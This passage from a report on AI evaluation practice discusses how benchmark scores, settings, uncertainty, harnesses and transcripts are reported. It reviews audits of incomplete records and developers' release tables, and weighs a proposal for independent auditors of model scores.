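The interval treats each task, not each attempt, as one observation. The success rates for the 400 tasks have a standard deviation of 41.7 points. Dividing by √400 gives a standard error of 2.1 points, and therefore a margin of about 4.1 points. If the result is meant to cover only these 400 tasks, and not similar ones, the margin is 1.4 points.

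The tester could have reported other headline numbers from the same runs. Larch scores 76.0% if one success in four attempts is enough, and 46.0% if it has to succeed all four times. If the 16 copied fixes count, the single-attempt score rises to 63.0%. A company with good automatic tests might care about the 76.0%, while one that wants to run Larch unsupervised should look at the 46.0%.

The budget entries show that Larch would probably score above 62.0% with more tokens. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added two points, a rate of about 6.6 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat only if a tenfold increase adds less than one point. If all 48 attempts that reached a limit had succeeded with more time or tokens, the score would have been 65.0%.

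Readers can easily check the cost from the prices. At $2 per million new input tokens, $0.20 per million re-read tokens and $10 per million output tokens, an average attempt costs $0.20 + $0.22 + $0.40 = $0.82. Dividing that by the success rate gives the $1.32 cost per success.

Most entries come from the harness's logs, so software could fill them in. A person still has to write the claim, review the suspicious attempts and disclose the free access. The tester may be unable to complete the last row, because only the developer knows what happens on its servers.

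### Fixed or tailored settings

The proposals all call for consistent grading in comparisons, but they leave testers to decide how much else to hold constant. The Network says this depends on the comparison's purpose, while OpenAI wants a controlled comparison for any claim that one model beats another. Larch's record follows OpenAI's rule, so it may understate the ability of a model that works badly in the chosen harness.

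Makers of AI hardware faced a similar choice and adopted both approaches in MLPerf, a set of speed tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. In its *closed division*, every company has to run the same model, or a mathematically equivalent version, and reach a set level of accuracy, so differences in speed come from the chips and their software. In its *open division*, companies can change or retrain the model to show what their hardware can do under other conditions. Batzner and colleagues include MLPerf among the shared protocols that have improved comparability in AI.

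Release tables could use the same two labels, with scores from a shared harness in a closed column and scores from the developer's own product in an open one. Readers could then see when a table mixes the two. ARC Prize already makes a similar distinction between its standard harness and its provider adapter.

The closed division would be harder to define for language models, though. MLPerf can fix the model because it tests hardware, but language model benchmarks compare the models themselves, so testers would have to agree on a harness that suits models from different developers. Some developers might also tune their models to that harness once it became the standard.

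### One number or a curve

Under most of the proposals, testers would explain a single score. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that benchmark makers encourage "anytime curves", which show the score at each budget. It would also require every report to state the token or step limit, the sampling settings and access to tools. Noam Brown also wants curves, as described earlier. OpenAI's list requires only that testers report the budget and state clearly if the score was still rising when the budget ran out.

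Larch's scores at 1 million and 2.5 million tokens come from the same 1,600 attempts as the 62.0% score, calculated with McFadyen and colleagues' method. Every Eval Ever's file for individual questions could store how many tokens each attempt had used when it succeeded, so that anyone could calculate the score at a smaller budget.

These points wouldn't resolve METR's concern that a model might plan differently if it knew it had a smaller budget, and they can't show what would happen above 5 million tokens. But publishing them takes almost no work, and readers could use them to see whether the ranking depends on the budget. Requiring separate runs at every budget seems worthwhile only for tests that inform major safety decisions. Even the Network, whose members include well-funded government institutes, leaves open what evaluators with little money should do first.

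### How much to publish

Publishing transcripts creates the sharpest conflict between openness and fair testing. The Princeton University researchers want NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a condition for judging an agent's safety, because a final score can hide serious mistakes made along the way. When they reviewed transcripts from a customer-service test, for example, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation. But a transcript usually contains the task and, if the model succeeded, the answer, so publishing every transcript also makes the benchmark public.

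ISED proposes sharing different amounts of detail with different readers. The public gets enough to understand the result, governments and other trusted evaluators can see more sensitive material, and the developer gets the details it needs to fix a problem. For tests on weapons or cyberattacks, ISED suggests that the public version explain how experts built and checked the questions, perhaps with artificial examples. Such examples could also help a developer meet STREAM's request for sample questions without revealing dangerous information. The drawback is that most readers have to trust the few people who saw the withheld details.

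Benchmark makers can sometimes avoid the problem by generating new questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends that they publish the program that writes the questions but keep its seeds secret, which are the random numbers that determine which questions it writes. Outsiders can then inspect the method and practise on similar questions without seeing the real test. This works well for logic puzzles and some mathematics, where software can also work out the answers. It is much harder for tasks like those in RepairTest, which depend on real projects.

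Evaluators can keep questions private and still report the settings they used. The university group could withhold all 400 tasks and every transcript without changing the entries on Larch's version, thinking setting, budget, attempts and cost.

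## Do published reports meet these standards, and what stands in the way?

Very few published scores come with a record as full as Larch 2's. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues used their Evaluation Cards software to check about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the results, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

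The results came from 30 organisations and reached the database as converted test logs, copies of public leaderboards and contributions from volunteers. Software then sorted them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

A combination passed the check only if its record gave both the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model could write. For agent tests, the record also had to name the harness, describe the steps of the run and state its limits.

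| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations that lack at least one basic setting | 96.5% |
| Combinations without a token limit | 95.6% |
| Combinations without a temperature | 93.9% |
| Agent tests without the steps and limits of the run | 100% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with a single reporter | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Groups of scores from several organisations that differ by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% of 181 |
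| Documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark | 10.7% |

Records of developers' own results were the least complete. The database had scores from both the developer and a third party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. For these pairs, the third-party records had 16.6% of the basic settings filled in, and the developers' records had 0.0%.

However, a setting missing from the database may still appear in a footnote or a system card. The database also isn't a random sample, and it over-represents English-language benchmarks and frontier models.

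A few large sources can also dominate such figures. In Every Eval Ever, the database behind the cards, only 2% of results include the name of the platform that ran the model. Batzner and colleagues calculate that the share rises to 27% if each of the 31 source formats counts equally. In May 2026, 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers. Anyone who copies a score from a results table can miss the settings in the paper's appendix.

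The median documentation figure of 10.7% is low mainly because two-thirds of the benchmarks had no separate description in the database yet, so it is little evidence about the benchmarks themselves. Most of the 28 fields depend on that description, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description had 93% of the fields filled in, and the rest had 11%.

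The check is too lenient in one respect. The thinking level isn't among the basic settings, so a record could pass without showing whether the model ran at low or max effort.

### When sources disagree

Tests with the same name can give scores up to 20 points apart, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Reuel and colleagues flagged a disagreement between organisations if

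*(highest score − lowest score) / (top of the scale − bottom of the scale) > 0.05*.

The threshold is five points on a test scored from 0 to 100%. The rule doesn't account for chance. AIME has 30 problems, so two extra correct answers add 6.7 points, and two sound runs of the same model can easily differ by enough to be flagged.

The 51.9% figure also depends on which scores are included. Of the about 900 pairs of model and benchmark with more than one reporter, only 7.2% had a flagged disagreement. The rate is probably much lower because many of these reporters used different metrics, so their scores could not be compared. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 166 models had results from at least two organisations, but only six entries exceeded the threshold.

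Some flags may come from errors in matching names. The researchers checked 200 names of each type by hand and found that the software had matched 98.3% of model names correctly but only 77.4% of benchmark names. In one flagged case, Hugging Face reported an MMLU-Pro score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 to 90 billion parameters, so the two scores may belong to different models.

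Researchers need a model's answers to individual questions to find out why scores differ. Batzner and colleagues reran three older open-weight models on 14 benchmarks from HELM and compared the results with the official ones question by question. Most results agreed closely, but some differed for surprising reasons.

On a test of matching product listings, the old and new runs used the same data, instructions and random seed, yet had no questions in common. An update to a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows, so the same seed picked different products. On a reasoning test, Pythia-6.9B had an official score of zero because all its recorded answers were blank. The model had started each answer with a line break, which the harness treated as the end of the answer. The new run used different software, and the model gave real answers and scored slightly above zero.

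On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the individual scores matched. The test's instructions call for random sampling, so chance could explain the mismatches. A reader with only the total scores couldn't have told these three cases apart.

### Three safety reports from 2025

An older study checked far fewer results in much more detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, published in October 2025, compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two researchers judged each criterion independently and settled disagreements with a third. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

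The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The companies could have improved a lot by copying one another, since 16 of the 23 criteria were partly or fully met by at least one report. On a virology test, for example, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals.

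None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no example questions and didn't state which results would have changed the company's conclusion. They also didn't give a full account of elicitation, which would include the prompts, harness, sampling and inference compute.

The virology test also shows how a missing explanation can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model had to choose one correct answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed the recommendation because it came after the report, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

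The researchers chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time, so the average report was probably worse. All three researchers helped write STREAM. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and the three models are now long out of date.

### Release tables in 2026

More recent releases disclose some settings clearly and leave others out. The examples below date from June to November 2026.

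| Item | Clear | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking setting | Anthropic, November: Fable 5.2 at xhigh and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium on FrontierCode | OpenAI, September: best score at any effort, with no level named |
| Budget | OpenAI, September: no time limit for its own models on ExploitGym | OpenAI, September: no ExploitGym score within the limit |
| Harness | Z.ai, August: GLM-5.3 in Claude Code on ExploitBench | OpenAI, September: a single speed figure for a new model and a new harness |
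| Attempts | Z.ai, August: credit for success in any of three rounds on ExploitBench | OpenAI, September: no number of runs for GPQA-Diamond |
| Uncertainty | DeepSWE leaderboard, June: ±4 points for Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI, September: no margin of error for GPQA-Diamond |
| Rivals' scores | Meta, September: DeepSWE scores from the public leaderboard | OpenAI, September: no word on who ran the Claude models on ExploitGym |

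OpenAI appears often in the last column partly because its notes are detailed enough for readers to see the gaps. The only clear example of a margin of error comes from a benchmark's leaderboard, not from a developer.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completes tasks on Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra ran in a faster version of the Codex harness. Codex customers get both the new model and the faster harness. A company that uses a different harness can't tell from this figure how much faster Astra would be in its own harness.

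A note about safeguards can matter just as much. In Anthropic's September table, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on the business test AutomationBench and Fable 5 scored 17.1%. The software company Vellum calls this the biggest relative jump in the table, but adds that Fable 5 scored zero wherever its safeguards intervened. Some of the improvement may therefore come from different safeguards.

Developers still copy one another's scores. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June release listed Fable 5 at 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. OpenAI had published the same 58.6% in April, so Anthropic probably copied it. If so, the 21.7-point lead comes from comparing tests run by two different companies.

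Independent testers don't always use the settings that customers use, either. Artificial Analysis scores Astra 57 on its Intelligence Index and puts "Max" in the model's label, but lists medium as the default effort. Customers who keep the default get less thinking than went into that score.

### Why reports leave things out

The weeks before a launch are busy, so if technical faults ruin three of ten planned runs, a company may report an average of five instead of delaying the release. Anthropic, for example, has switched between five and ten runs on GPQA. But a deadline is a poor reason to omit the number of runs, which takes seconds to write down.

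Cost is a better excuse for copying rivals' scores and skipping repeated runs. Astra at max effort costs an average of $6.24 per task on the Artificial Analysis index. At that price, running one model five times on a 400-task benchmark would cost about $12,500. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all 230,000 results in their database would cost about $221,000 at a mid-range model's prices and $368,000 at a more expensive model's. These estimates exclude agent tests, long thinking and repeated runs. A large AI company could easily afford these amounts, but most university groups could not.

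Some details stay secret for commercial or security reasons. The 2025 STREAM check recommends sharing these details with an independent party, who could then confirm publicly that the tests followed good practice.

Marketing also discourages detailed reporting. A higher score attracts attention regardless of the caveats in its footnotes, and a company loses little by being vague when its rivals are vague too. Still, Jan Batzner, who co-leads Every Eval Ever, told IBM Research that more detail could especially help small model providers.

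Companies that want to agree on one harness face a harder problem, because a harness can suit one model much better than another. Batzner and colleagues give these results for CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45 tasks that involve reproducing published research:

| Model | In Claude Code | In CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

Opus 4.5 solves 16 more tasks than its predecessor in Claude Code but four fewer in CORE-Agent, a difference that could be due to chance. Even so, if a standard had allowed only CORE-Agent, readers would have missed a very large improvement.

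### A proposal for outside auditors

A proposal from May 2026 would have outside auditors run the benchmarks in release tables. A developer would choose the benchmarks and give an auditor access to its new model at least a week before launch. The auditor would test every model by the same method and publish the results on launch day. If the developer wanted to use its own harness, the auditor would run the model in both that harness and the standard one, and report both scores.

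Auditors could specialise in areas such as programming or biosecurity. They could also run a developer's in-house tests on rival models without making the questions public. Until such auditors exist, the proposal is for companies to agree on shared methods for public benchmarks and to publish a joint report on current and older models.

One precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Carmakers now take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. The other precedent is accounting. The United States introduced common accounting rules after the Great Depression, and in 2002, after more corporate scandals, it set up a board to oversee auditors.

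Neither precedent fits perfectly. A car stays much the same after its crash test, whereas a developer can change a closed model's filters the next day. In accounting, companies pay their own auditors, and the 2002 reforms followed scandals that those auditors had failed to prevent. US law also requires listed companies to be audited, while the AI proposal is voluntary. Its supporters hope the first company to join would make the others look secretive, or that governments and large customers would demand audited scores before signing contracts.

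The plan lets developers choose the benchmarks, which is a weakness because they could pick the most flattering ones. Auditors could avoid this by committing to a list in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Access would be difficult too. An auditor could publish scores with and without a model's safety filters, but would still have to verify that the model it tested was the one on sale, which the proposal admits is hard. Developers may also be reluctant to share a powerful model early. The Next Web (2026) reported that only a limited set of organisations had access to OpenAI's Astra at launch.

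To keep auditors independent, the proposal would make them nonprofits funded by companies, governments and donors. No single funder would be essential, and companies would have no seats on their boards. This would help, but a few companies would still supply both the models and much of the money. An auditor that upset one of these companies could lose early access to its models even if the auditor's budget was safe.

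A week may be too little time for the auditor to test a model, and the developer may find even that too long. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models within three days in September 2026, so a single auditor would have had to test all four at once. If a developer fixed a fault just before launch, the auditor would have to repeat the tests or publish scores for a slightly different model.

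Standard tests can also stop being useful within months, so an auditor with a fixed list could end up running outdated ones. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test can't measure further progress. Models may also have already seen some of the older software flaws in the test, so OpenAI built a new version from flaws dating from June to August 2026.

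Euro NCAP deals with this by revising its tests and stating that ratings from different periods aren't comparable. AI auditors would need to revise their tests much more often, since SWE-bench Verified was retired about 18 months after its release. After each revision, they would have to retest older models to keep the scores comparable, which is impossible once a developer has withdrawn a closed model.
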